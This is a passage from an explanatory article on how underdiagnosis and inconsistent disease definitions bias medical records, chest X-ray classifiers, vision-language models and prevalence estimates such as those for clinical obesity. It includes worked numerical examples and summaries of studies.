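Qian, Li and Chen (2026), in *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, linked a national survey of older Americans to Medicare claims so that they did not have to rely on people's memory of their diagnoses. They applied a published algorithm to the survey data and classified 3,429 people as having dementia. They then searched the claims for a dementia diagnosis, from three years before the interview that first indicated dementia to one year after it.

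In one study, 55.7% of White, 49.1% of Black and 46.1% of Hispanic people received a timely diagnosis. After adjustment for age, sex and health, the odds of a timely diagnosis were 29% lower for Black people and 39% lower for Hispanic people than for White people. Among those diagnosed late, the delay averaged 37 months for White people, 44 for Black people and 55 for Hispanic people. A label taken from a few years of claims would count many of these patients as healthy.

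Earlier research has found that dementia is more common in Black and Hispanic Americans than in White Americans. Poorer detection in these groups therefore makes the difference look smaller than it is. The choice of codes can also cause more cases to be missed. Among people with a timely diagnosis, only 22% had a recorded code of Alzheimer's disease, while 23% had "Other persistent mental disorders due to conditions classified elsewhere".

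Education statistically accounted for 48% of the difference between Black and White people and 62% of the difference between Hispanic and White people. Qian and colleagues suggest that people with less schooling may be less likely to recognize early symptoms and seek help. But the algorithm used as the reference standard may also wrongly classify some healthy people with little schooling as having dementia. Doctors would then be right not to diagnose them, and education would seem to explain a gap that was partly caused by the algorithm's errors. The researchers chose this algorithm because it estimates dementia prevalence by race more accurately than the alternatives, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

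Underdiagnosis can vary as much by place as by ethnicity. *Inequities in Dementia Diagnosis* found that 83% of Brazilians aged 60 or over who met criteria for dementia had no diagnosis. The share was 90% in poorer regions and 76% in richer ones. *Expected and diagnosed rates of mild cognitive impairment and dementia* compared Medicare diagnoses of mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia, with the number of cases a statistical model predicted. Doctors had diagnosed 7.9% of the expected cases. This method requires no new examinations, but any error in the model's expected rate for a group causes an error in that group's estimated detection rate.

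### Heart disease in women

Studies have found that doctors miss heart attacks more often in women than in men, but estimates of the difference vary. *Challenges and Burdens in the Coronary Artery Disease Care Pathway* reports that doctors misdiagnose acute coronary syndrome in 5% of women and 3% of men. *Sex-Based Differences in the Presentation of Myocardial Infarction* cites a study of 563 people in which about 30% of heart attacks in women went undiagnosed, compared with 16% in men. The second figures are probably higher because they include heart attacks that the patients themselves did not recognize.

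Heart attacks are also less common in women than in men of the same age, so their lower recorded rate is partly genuine. If there are no false positives, the two effects multiply:

recorded ratio of men to women = true ratio × (detection rate in men / detection rate in women)

With detection rates of 84% for men and 70% for women, the recorded ratio of men's to women's heart attacks is 1.2 times the true ratio. If men actually had twice as many heart attacks as women, they would appear to have 2.4 times as many.

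For angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, the gap seems larger. *Gender disparities in delayed angina diagnosis* used NHANES data from 2001 to 2020 to find people who reported symptoms of angina but no diagnosis of it or of coronary artery disease. Of the 874 people it found, 63% were women. After adjustment, women had 2.61 times the odds of missed angina that men had (95% confidence interval 1.73 to 3.94). However, reported symptoms are weaker evidence of disease than a blood test. If women more often have similar chest pain from other causes, some of these missed cases were not heart disease.

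### Autism in girls

Autism has no laboratory test, and estimates of how many autistic girls doctors miss range from very few to most. *Expanding Understanding of Autism Spectrum Disorder in Girls and Women* reports that American monitoring sites recorded autism in 49.2 of every 1,000 boys and 14.3 of every 1,000 girls in 2022, a ratio of 3.4 to 1.

Much of the sex difference in autism diagnosis disappears by adulthood in Sweden. HealthDay's *male to female ratio for autism has decreased over time* (2026) describes a study by Fyfe and colleagues, who followed 2,756,779 children born there between 1985 and 2020, of whom 2.8% received an autism diagnosis. In 2022, the male-to-female ratio by age 20 was 1.2, according to Medical Dialogues' *Autism Diagnosis Rates Nearly Equal Between Males and Females by Early Adulthood*. Many girls receive their diagnosis as teenagers, so a dataset that ends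 at age 10 would label them as not autistic.

The ratio of men to women among adults diagnosed with autism has also changed too fast for biology to be the cause. *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010* found that it fell from 4.1 in 2010 to 2.2 in 2023 among British adults with a recorded diagnosis. Clinicians and patients must have changed how they recognize autism. Either ratio could be closer to the truth, because clinicians could have missed women in 2010, become too ready to diagnose them later, or both.

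Some autistic women receive another diagnosis first. BMJ Group's *Study raises questions around why female individuals are diagnosed later than males* (2026) quotes a warning, from an editorial published with the Swedish study, that doctors are likely to diagnose autistic women with mood or personality disorders instead. Their records would then contain false positives for those conditions.

Estimates of the true ratio of autistic males to females differ widely. Minutoli, Marraffa and colleagues (2026), in *Female gender and autism*, cite population screening studies that suggest about 3.25 males for each female. McCrossin (2022), in *Finding the True Number of Females with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, estimated three males for every four females and concluded that 80% of autistic females are still undiagnosed at 18.

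The formula for heart attacks gives very different results for the American figures depending on the true ratio of autistic boys to girls. Girls' detection rate is about 94% of boys' if the true ratio is 3.25, but only 22% if it is 0.75, as McCrossin estimates. McCrossin's estimate is less reliable because it extrapolates from 1,711 children in a clinical dataset to girls who never reached a clinic. But screening studies may also miss girls if their questionnaires describe autism as it appears in boys.

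### Endometriosis and the limits of diagnostic delay

In endometriosis, tissue similar to the lining of the uterus grows outside the uterus, often causing pelvic pain. Doctors have traditionally confirmed it by surgery, which researchers cannot perform on a random sample of healthy women. *Revisiting the impact of race/ethnicity in endometriosis* summarizes a review of 18 studies. Compared with White women, Black women had about half the odds of a diagnosis (odds ratio 0.49), and Asian women had higher odds (1.63). The odds ratio for Hispanic women was 0.46, but its confidence interval (0.14 to 1.50) is compatible with no difference.

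The same article describes a study of American nurses in which the rate of surgically confirmed endometriosis among Black women was 0.6 times the rate among White women. Education and access to care vary less among nurses than among women in general, so poor access is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Either endometriosis is less common in Black women or doctors are slower to suspect it.

Evidence on delays offers some support for the second explanation. Imbroane, Fazeli and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Age, Race, Ethnicity, and Body Mass Index*, found that Black and Hispanic women waited longer for a diagnosis after seeking care for pelvic pain, but *A decade to wait* found no significant difference in delay between ethnic groups in New Zealand. The average delay there was 9.4 years for women of only European descent, 9.7 for Māori, 10.1 for Pasifika and 8.1 for Asian women.

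Delays are a poor substitute for detection rates, though, because only women who are eventually diagnosed have a measurable delay. A group with many undiagnosed cases could still have a short average delay. Nobody yet knows how much of the racial difference in recorded endometriosis reflects a difference in how common the disease is.

### Schizophrenia in Black Americans

Records can also contain too many diagnoses in a disadvantaged group. *The weaponization of medicine* summarizes a meta-analysis by Olbert and colleagues, who found that Black Americans were about 2.4 times as likely as White Americans to be diagnosed with schizophrenia. One common explanation is that doctors mistake mood disorders for schizophrenia more often in Black patients. *Racial differences in the major clinical symptom domains of bipolar disorder* discusses this possibility and notes that community surveys find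 few racial differences in bipolar disorder but include too few cases to rule such differences out.

Olbert and colleagues found that the gap in schizophrenia diagnoses between Black and White patients was not significantly smaller in studies that used structured interviews or symptom checklists than in studies that did not, though they could not exclude a small effect. If misdiagnosis explained the entire gap, careful interviews should expose many errors. Assuming that schizophrenia is equally common in both groups, that doctors detect it equally well, and that White patients never receive the diagnosis wrongly, 1.4 of every 2.4 diagnoses in Black patients, or 58%, would be wrong.

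This is evidence that hasty diagnosis is not the only cause. The gap could still be an error, because an interviewer who misunderstands a patient's answers can make the same mistake as the doctor. *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits*, a study of outpatient visits from 2010 to 2015, found that Black patients had nearly twice the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis. According to the study, such data cannot separate misdiagnosis from a true difference, which could result from trauma and discrimination. If the excess is partly misdiagnosis, a model trained on these records will overestimate Black patients' risk of schizophrenia and underestimate their risk of mood disorders.

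### What a model learns from unequal detection

Suppose again that 10% of people in each of two groups have a disease, and that doctors detect 90% of cases in group A and 60% in group B, but now with no false positives. The recorded rates are then 9% and 6%, and a model perfectly calibrated to each group's records will predict these rates on average. If a health system offers a prevention program to every group with an average predicted risk above 8%, it will offer the program to group A and not group B, although the disease is equally common in both.

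The mistake is worse if the program is meant to find people with undiagnosed disease, because the health system would screen the group with fewer of them. Among 10,000 people in each group, 100 in group A and 400 in group B have the disease without a diagnosis. These are 1.1% of the people without a diagnosis in group A and 4.3% in group B.

If the two groups are equally large and otherwise alike, a model that cannot infer group membership would predict 7.5% for both, so neither would reach the cut-off.

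Suppose the system instead applies the 8% cut-off to individual patients. If doctors are equally likely to detect the disease in every ill member of a group, each patient's recorded risk is her true risk times the group's detection rate. Patients in group A then qualify at a true risk of 8.9%, and patients in group B only at 13.3%. Multiplying every risk in a group by the same number preserves the ranking within that group, but it can change how patients from different groups rank against each other.

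The ranking within a group can be wrong if illness is more likely to be detected in some members than in others. Suppose half of group B would have unusual symptoms if they became ill, and the other half typical ones.

| Half of group B | True risk | Detection rate | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual symptoms | 12% | 40% | 4.8% |
| Typical symptoms | 8% | 90% | 7.2% |

If the model can use other features to tell the two halves apart, it will rank the healthier half as higher risk. In general, two groups of patients stay in the correct order only if the ratio of their detection rates (higher-risk group to lower-risk group) is greater than the ratio of their true risks (lower-risk group to higher-risk group). Here the detection ratio is 0.44 and the risk ratio is 0.67, so the order reverses.

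Group B as a whole still has a true prevalence of 10%, a detection rate of 60% and a recorded prevalence of 6%. To tell whether the ranking was right, a developer would need detection rates for smaller subgroups as well as these totals. The American survey provides such rates for diabetes by age. Doctors detect about 63% of cases in adults under 45 and 84% in those aged 65 or over. Because detection is better where the disease is more common, a model trained on diagnoses would rank the two age groups correctly but exaggerate the difference between them. The older group has about six times the true prevalence of the younger group and about eight times its recorded prevalence.

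## What image models learn from underdiagnosed groups

Underdiagnosis can bias models that read images as well as those that read health records. A chest X-ray can show fluid around a lung whether or not anyone notices it, but a model learns what disease looks like from labels, and in most large X-ray collections, software extracts those labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook a condition more often in women, the collection will contain images of ill women labeled as healthy.

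*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether X-ray models miss more disease in some groups than in others. The researchers trained neural networks on three American collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also trained one on all three combined (707,626 images). An image has the label "no finding" if its report describes none of the listed conditions as present. The researchers counted a case as missed when a model predicted "no finding" for a patient whose report recorded a disease. A hospital that used such a model for triage would give these patients low priority.

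### Which patients the models missed

The missed-case rate is the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model classifies as healthy. This table shows which groups had the highest rates.

| Training and test data | Sex | Age | Age, female patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Female | Under 20 | Under 20 |
| CheXpert | Female | 20–40 | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 | Male | Over 80 | Under 20 |
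| All three | Female | Under 20 | Under 20 |

The gaps varied in size. In an earlier version of the study, *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues describe the difference between women and men in CheXpert as slight. ChestX-ray14 may differ from the other datasets because it has very few patients over 80 and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses that its institutes are studying.

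Only MIMIC-CXR recorded race and insurance. In that collection, the model missed cases at a higher rate among Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid than among other groups. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of the affected groups. It was higher for Hispanic women than for White women, and highest for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

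Groups with more missed cases generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reasoned that a model that was simply less accurate for a group should make more errors of both kinds. They concluded that the models were selectively calling patients in these groups healthy, and might be amplifying doctors' own underdiagnosis of them.

### Prevalence can produce the same pattern

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not identify the cause of the unequal error rates. The groups differ in age and other characteristics, in how common disease is, and perhaps in how accurately their images are labeled. Any of these differences can produce unequal error rates, but only a difference in labeling accuracy would mean that the model had learned from underdiagnosis.

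Prevalence differs a great deal. In CheXpert, 7% of images of White women over 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 21% of images of Black women under 40. The researchers had used a single cut-off for everyone, and a simple calculation shows what that does. Suppose that every label is correct and that a model ranks patients equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.84. Its predictions are calibrated in each group, and it calls a patient healthy if the predicted probability of "no finding" is above 30%. If healthy and ill patients' scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the results are:

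| | White women over 40 | Black women under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| True share with no finding | 7% | 21% |
| Ill patients called healthy (missed cases) | 3% | 15% |
| Healthy patients called ill (false alarms) | 70% | 36% |
| Patients called healthy who are ill | 54% | 47% |

An ambiguous image is more likely to come from a healthy person in the second group than in the first, so the model misses more of that group's ill patients and raises fewer false alarms, even though no doctor underdiagnosed anyone. The inverse pattern therefore rules out simple noise but doesn't show that the model learned from biased labels. The last row also fits the study's finding that, among patients the model called healthy, female and younger patients were less likely to be ill than male and older ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attributed that result to prevalence.

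The other main objection is that any errors in the training labels were also in the test labels, because the researchers had divided each collection at random. If radiologists recorded disease in only 75 of 100 ill women, a model that copied them perfectly would appear to make no errors, while one that found all 100 would appear to raise 25 false alarms. The measured gaps are reliable only if the test labels are mostly right. But then the training labels are mostly right too, and the model could not have learned much underdiagnosis from them.

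Bernhardt and colleagues also doubted the labels in general. The software's CheXpert labels had an F1 score of 0.76 for "no finding" when compared with radiologists' annotations. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true cases found. If the two shares were equal, about a quarter of the "no finding" labels would be wrong. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had also counted uncertain mentions as negative, so a patient whose report said only "possible pneumonia" could be labeled healthy.

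Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, published a related criticism in the same journal.

### What the dispute settled

Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a short news article, that the original researchers replied by agreeing with several points, including those about prevalence, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to extract labels. They maintained that the data contain biases that developers must address before anyone uses such models in clinics.

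Their original paper had already argued that the cause matters less than the critics suggest. If a model misses more cases in one group because disease is rarer there, the ill members of that group still go without treatment. Part of the finding also holds despite the objection about test labels. The study counted missed cases only among people whose reports recorded a disease, so these were real errors by the model wherever the reports were correct. In the example of the 100 women, any missed cases among the 75 with a recorded disease would be real failures, and the test would not count the 25 whom the radiologists had overlooked.

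The study therefore shows that a single cut-off would have sent home a larger share of the ill patients in some groups, but not that the models learned this from underdiagnosis. The remedy depends on the cause, because a hospital can respond to a difference in prevalence by changing the cut-off for each group, while wrong labels require someone to look at the images again. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues pointed out that separate cut-offs also have problems. With their categories for sex, age, race and insurance, a hospital would need 2 × 5 × 6 × 3 = 180 cut-offs, many based on only a few patients.

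Later work suggests that differences in age and disease prevalence explain only part of the gap. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained similar models on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of Black patients' images and 29% of White patients' images had the label "no finding". Resampling the test sets so that the groups had similar ages and disease rates removed part of the disparities. Resampling cannot correct wrong labels, so the remaining disparities could reflect the models, the labels or both.

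### Mislabeling a quarter of one group's cases

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by introducing the label errors themselves. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) did this in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, and Jones and Glocker (2025) describe the experiments again in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. The 2023 study used five collections of X-rays, skin photographs and retinal photographs. In each collection, the researchers divided the patients into two groups, for instance by sex, and relabeled a random 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative. They trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on images with unchanged labels.

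The researchers also measured subgroup separability, meaning how easily a model can tell from an image which group the patient belongs to. To do this, they trained other models to predict group membership and calculated their AUROC. The last column below is the share of positive cases in the affected group multiplied by 25%, which is roughly the share of that group's labels they changed.

| Images | Affected group | AUROC for predicting group | Labels changed in that group |
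|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (PAPILA) | Female | 0.64 | 5% |
| Skin (HAM10000) | Female | 0.72 | 3% |
| Skin (HAM10000) | 60 and over | 0.80 | 7% |
| Retina (PAPILA) | 60 and over | 0.81 | 8% |
| Skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | Darker skin | 0.89 | 3% |
| X-ray (CheXpert) | 60 and over | 0.92 | 24% |
| X-ray (MIMIC-CXR) | 60 and over | 0.93 | 19% |
| X-ray (CheXpert) | Non-White | 0.94 | 23% |
| X-ray (MIMIC-CXR) | Non-White | 0.95 | 16% |
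| X-ray (CheXpert) | Female | 0.98 | 23% |
| X-ray (MIMIC-CXR) | Female | 0.99 | 17% |

The wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the AUROC for predicting the group was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy fell for the mislabeled group, and it fell further as the group became easier to recognize. Accuracy mostly did not fall for the other group. The exception was men in MIMIC-CXR, perhaps because a model that learns a separate rule for each sex has fewer images to learn each one from.

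### Why it matters whether a model can recognize the group

Jones and Glocker explain the result by splitting a model's prediction into two parts. For an image x, a label y and possible groups a:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, a) × P(a | x)

The first term is the rule that fits group a's labels, and the second is the probability that the patient belongs to group a. If the image shows which group the patient belongs to, one of these probabilities is close to 1, and the model can apply that group's rule, including its errors. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the model must use the same average of the two rules for everyone.

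Suppose that in both group A and group B, 60% of patients whose images show a certain shadow have a disease. Group A's labels are correct, but a quarter of the cases in group B are labeled healthy, so only 45% of group B's images with this shadow have a positive label. A model that can distinguish the groups will predict 60% for a patient in group A and 45% for one in group B. If doctors investigate anything above 50%, they will miss the disease in group B. If the groups are equally large, a model that cannot distinguish them will predict 52.5% for both, because group A's correct labels raise the prediction for group B, and doctors will investigate both patients.

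The protection is incomplete because the shared prediction is still too low, and it is now too low for patients in group A as well. If group B made up 90% of the data, the shared prediction would be 46.5%, and doctors would overlook both patients. Comparing predictions between the two groups would not reveal the problem, because the model would treat both groups identically.

The theory is sound, but the experiments are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Every X-ray result is above 0.9 and every other result is below, so the experiments also compare X-rays with other kinds of image. Disease is much more common in the X-ray collections, so the researchers changed 16% to 24% of the affected group's labels there, compared with 3% to 8% elsewhere. If a model missed an extra quarter of cases, its accuracy would fall by 23 percentage points for women in CheXpert but only 3 points for women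 in HAM10000. A drop that small is harder to detect, particularly in PAPILA, which has only 420 images.

The chest X-ray and skin experiments by Ceccon and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they measured the share of positive cases a model detected, rather than its overall accuracy. Label errors widened the gap in both kinds of image. This supports the explanation but suggests that 0.9 is not a sharp boundary.

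### Recognizing a group without using it

To examine what the models had learned, Jones and colleagues also froze each trained network and retrained only its last layer to predict the patient's group. Networks trained on the altered labels encoded more about the group when their images contained more information about it. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant association.

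A network can contain information about a patient's race without using it to detect disease, so evidence that it encodes race does not by itself show that race affects its diagnoses. Glocker and colleagues compare this to sorting objects by color and by shape. Both tasks may draw on the same measurements, even if knowing an object's shape doesn't help to name its color.

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger encoding leads to larger gaps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and found gaps of up to 30% between age groups in the rate of missed cases. Models that encoded more about a patient's demographics tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 for the combinations of disease and group they highlight. Training methods that discourage such encoding reduced the gaps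 at the same hospital, but models that were fair there were often unfair elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations, models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps on outside data.

Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found no such relationship between how well features predict race and how much performance differs between groups. They studied Rad-DINO, a foundation model, which is a large network that developers train once on general data and then adapt to many tasks. Features from its early layers predicted race less well than those from later layers (AUROC of about 0.87 versus 0.95), yet produced some of the largest performance gaps between groups.

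The two results may be compatible. Yang and colleagues counted the cases missed at a cut-off, and a model misses more of a group's cases if it lowers the disease score of everyone in that group. Gupta and colleagues compared each group's AUROC, which such a shift doesn't change. They also balanced their test set for prevalence. Both studies used labels derived from reports for MIMIC-CXR.

### Image-and-text models compared with radiologists

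Some foundation models, such as CheXzero, learn from X-rays paired with their reports, without separate labels. CheXzero learned to match images from MIMIC-CXR with the accompanying text. To diagnose pneumonia, it compares a new image with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and chooses the closer match. This approach avoids the errors made by software that extracts labels from reports, but the radiologists' errors remain in the reports themselves.

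Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared CheXzero with radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. They used radiologists' annotations as the ground truth and three of the eight annotators as the human comparison. CheXzero was about as accurate as these three or better, with an AUROC of 0.94 for fluid around the lungs and 0.92 for an enlarged central chest. But the differences in missed cases between women and men, Black and White patients, and younger and older patients were larger for the model than for the radiologists.

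This is better evidence than the 2021 study because errors in reading reports cannot explain the gaps, and the radiologists faced the same differences in prevalence. In a separate test with 480 images from MIMIC-CXR, radiologists guessed patients' race only slightly better than chance, while a simple classifier attached to CheXzero identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. A model can therefore adjust its reading to a patient's race, which radiologists cannot do if they cannot see race in the image.

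The size of the gaps is much less certain. About 5% of CheXpert images are of Black patients and 2.6% are of Black women. If the test set has the same mix, it contains roughly 36 images of Black patients and 17 of Black women, and only some of those images show any given condition. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which are implausible for so few patients. They probably result from treating 1,000 resamples of the same images as independent data.

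Yang and colleagues also tested CheXzero on larger collections with labels of varying quality. In MIMIC-CXR, where software had extracted the labels from reports, the model missed more cases among female, Black and younger patients. The miss rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20%. The researchers also used 39,053 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection, that trained physicians had labeled by hand. The gap between women and men exceeded 5% for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exceeded 20% for 45 of them. The age gap for breathing tubes in the neck was 100%, which suggests that some groups had very few cases.

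Rare conditions make this problem worse. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examined VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection of images that radiologists had labeled directly. Its 1,500 test images included only 3 to 19 cases of each of the five rarest findings. With three cases, one miss changes the miss rate by 33 percentage points, even before the patients are divided by sex or age. The collection also lacks data on race and insurance.

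Learning from reports instead of labels had no consistent effect on fairness. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero, which learns from reports, with a conventional model of similar accuracy. CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR, the source of its training data, but generally larger ones on the four outside datasets.

### Equal error rates and a diagnosis missed in everyone

Newer image-and-text models can answer questions about an X-ray in words. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five small open models on 6,048 questions about ChestX-ray14 images. They used equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each finding, sex and age group, so prevalence could not explain any gap. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no difference by sex or age. Their test could reliably detect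 gaps of about 5 percentage points. The data did not include race.

Of the four models that Kale and Bajwa analyzed in detail, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed all 432 cases of collapsed lung (pneumothorax), while MedGemma and Lingshu caught 38% and 67% of them. A model that answers "no" for every patient has the same missed-case rate in every group, so it would look perfectly fair in a comparison of those rates.

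The labels came from reports, and many patients whose reports mentioned a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. When Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on Lingshu's internal signals, it identified collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.79, but this fell to 0.60 when they limited the positive cases to those without a visible drain. There were only 92 such cases, and a model had been used to detect the drains. Still, the drop suggests that part of the signal came from the treatment, much as an order for a lactate test can reveal that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

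Kale and Bajwa therefore repeated the test with 432 images on which radiologists had outlined the collapsed lung. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL again found none of the cases, so wrong labels cannot explain their failure. MedGemma found 47% and Lingshu 86%. Both sets of images come from Bethesda, Maryland, according to the 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, so the second test checked the labels more than it checked whether the models would fail at another hospital.

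## Combining cohorts that measure by different standards

Developers often combine data from several hospitals or studies to get more patients, and test finished models at new hospitals to see whether the models still work. Both practices assume that a label means the same thing everywhere. If two hospitals define sepsis differently, the sepsis label in a pooled dataset means different things depending on which hospital the patient came from.

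### What differs between cohorts

Cohorts may use different definitions of a disease. In the Massachusetts sepsis study, more than twice as many encounters met Sepsis-3 as met the definition for hospital quality reporting. Definitions of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, differ too. A patient whose creatinine rises from 1.5 to 1.8 mg/dl in two days has acute kidney injury under the 2012 KDIGO criteria, which accept a rise of 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours. By creatinine alone, she does not have it under the older RIFLE criteria, which require creatinine to rise by at least 50% or the estimated filtration rate to fall by more than 25%.

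Instruments also differ. Body fat, for example, can be measured by DXA or by bioimpedance, which passes a weak electric current through the body. *Unpacking adiposity* (Mancini, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) warns that such estimates agree rather poorly and that no standard makes different methods and devices comparable.

Coding rules change over time, even within one hospital. American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the ICD in October 2015, which shortened the period during which a heart attack is coded as acute from eight weeks to four. A patient who returned to hospital six weeks after a heart attack could therefore have received an acute code in 2014 but not in 2016. Financial incentives can also change how conditions are coded, as they did for depression.

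Labels for the same image can differ depending on who assigns them. Several teams have relabeled images from the NIH chest X-ray collection, whose original labels came from software that read the radiology reports. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, compared the new labels with the original positive labels and found generally poor agreement, with an F1 score as low as 10% for pneumonia. Two of the new label sets agreed better with each other, but their F1 score for opacity, the one finding both covered, was still only 73%.

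Some studies ask people about their health, and others examine them. NHANES asks American adults about diabetes and also tests their blood. A survey that only asked would miss more than a quarter of the cases NHANES finds.

### One definition, many rates of clinical obesity

Estimates can differ widely even when researchers start from the same definition. The Lancet commission defined clinical obesity as excess fat that has impaired an organ or limited everyday activities. Researchers have since estimated the share of American adults who have it at 9.7%, 35.5% and 53.8%. ConscienHealth's *Crunching Numbers on the Definition of Clinical Obesity* (2025) contrasts the two lower estimates, from Shen and Hu, who used NHANES, and Yao and colleagues, who used All of Us. Hirsh Elhence, Brian Lee and colleagues also used NHANES but produced the highest estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.4%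 to 56.2%, according to The Medical Republic.

Most of the gap between the lowest and highest estimates, 9.7% and 56.4%, must come from how the researchers applied the definition, because both estimates use similar NHANES data. Hwang and Laiteerapong (2026), in a second paper titled *Beyond BMI*, found clinical obesity in 56.4% of adults. They analyzed the same survey years as Shen and Hu, 2017–2020, with almost the same number of participants (8,174 versus 8,037). The data source may still explain some differences between NHANES and All of Us estimates, and Mancini and colleagues caution against comparing the two. NHANES examines a representative sample of the population, while All of Us recruits volunteers and draws partly on their health records.

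The pattern by age also differs between studies. Shen and Hu found clinical obesity in 11.9% of people aged 20 to 39 but only 8.2% of those aged 40 to 59. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Clinical Obesity in US Adults*, found that prevalence rose from 14.1% among people in their twenties to 83.7% among those aged 80 or over. High blood pressure and difficulty walking become more common with age, so counting them should not produce a lower rate in middle age than in younger adults. Shen and Hu probably applied the clinical criteria far more narrowly than other researchers, or in a different way.

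Their result looks more like other researchers' estimates of preclinical obesity, which is excess fat without such problems, though the resemblance could be a coincidence. When they used all the available body measurements, Hwang and Laiteerapong estimated its prevalence at 9.5% in the same years. Schiborn, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Preclinical and clinical obesity*, found it in 13.1% of adults under 45 but only 0.4% of those aged 65 or over.

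The other estimates are easier to explain if they are split into two parts:

clinical obesity = share with excess fat × share of those people with organ dysfunction or limited activities

The whole-number percentages in this table are rounded or follow from the studies' other figures.

| Study | Data | Excess fat | Of those, dysfunction or limited activities | Clinical obesity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
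| Schiborn and colleagues | NHANES 2017–2018 | 43.6% | 82.6% | 36.0% |
| Park and colleagues | NHANES 2017–2018 | 82% | 54% | 44.7% |
| Hwang and Laiteerapong, without hip measurements | NHANES 2017–2020 | 62.4% | 90% | 56.4% |
| Hwang and Laiteerapong, with hip measurements | NHANES 2017–2020 | 78.2% | 88% | 68.7% |
| Elhence, Lee and colleagues | NHANES 2021–2023 | 78% | 69% | 53.8% |
| Fourman and colleagues | All of Us | 68.6% | 52.7% | 36.1% |

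The first column of percentages depends mainly on whether someone with a lower BMI can qualify. Schiborn and colleagues considered only people with a high BMI, so their estimate could not have exceeded 43.6%. The other teams also counted people with two high body measurements, whatever their BMI. *Clinical obesity often hides behind a normal BMI* (epocrates, 2026) reports that Elhence and colleagues tried both rules and found excess fat in 41% of adults when they required a high BMI plus one other high measurement, and in 78% when any two or three high measurements were enough. Their estimate of 53.8% for clinical obesity is possible only with the wider rule.

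The number of available measurements can also affect how many people meet a definition. Hip data, needed to calculate waist-to-hip ratios, became available in NHANES only with the 2017–2020 survey. Hwang and Laiteerapong found that the share of adults with at least two high measurements rose from 57.3% in 2011–2016 to 77.3% in 2017–2020. Over the same period, the share with a large waist rose only from 57.5% to 60.7%, and the share with a high waist-to-height ratio from 79.9% to 81.4%. Most of the increase in adults with at least two high measurements came from adding a third measurement that could count toward the two. A developer who pooled both periods could mistake that increase for a sudden change in Americans' bodies.

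The studies also defined organ dysfunction differently. Park and colleagues and Hwang and Laiteerapong both included about 80% of adults in their widest categories of excess fat, but 54% of those people had dysfunction or limited activities in one study and 88% in the other. In Schiborn and colleagues' study, 71.1% of people with confirmed obesity met the cardiovascular criterion, for which high blood pressure, blood pressure medication or self-reported shortness of breath was enough. When the researchers changed the metabolic criterion to accept any single abnormality instead of requiring all of them, the share with clinical obesity rose from 82.6% to 96.3%. Yao and colleagues estimated that roughly a quarter of people could move between clinical and preclinical obesity depending on the criteria for metabolic disorders and physical impairments.

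Schiborn and colleagues found less excess fat than Fourman and colleagues did, but more dysfunction among the people who had it, so the close agreement between their figures (36.0% and 36.1%) is misleading.

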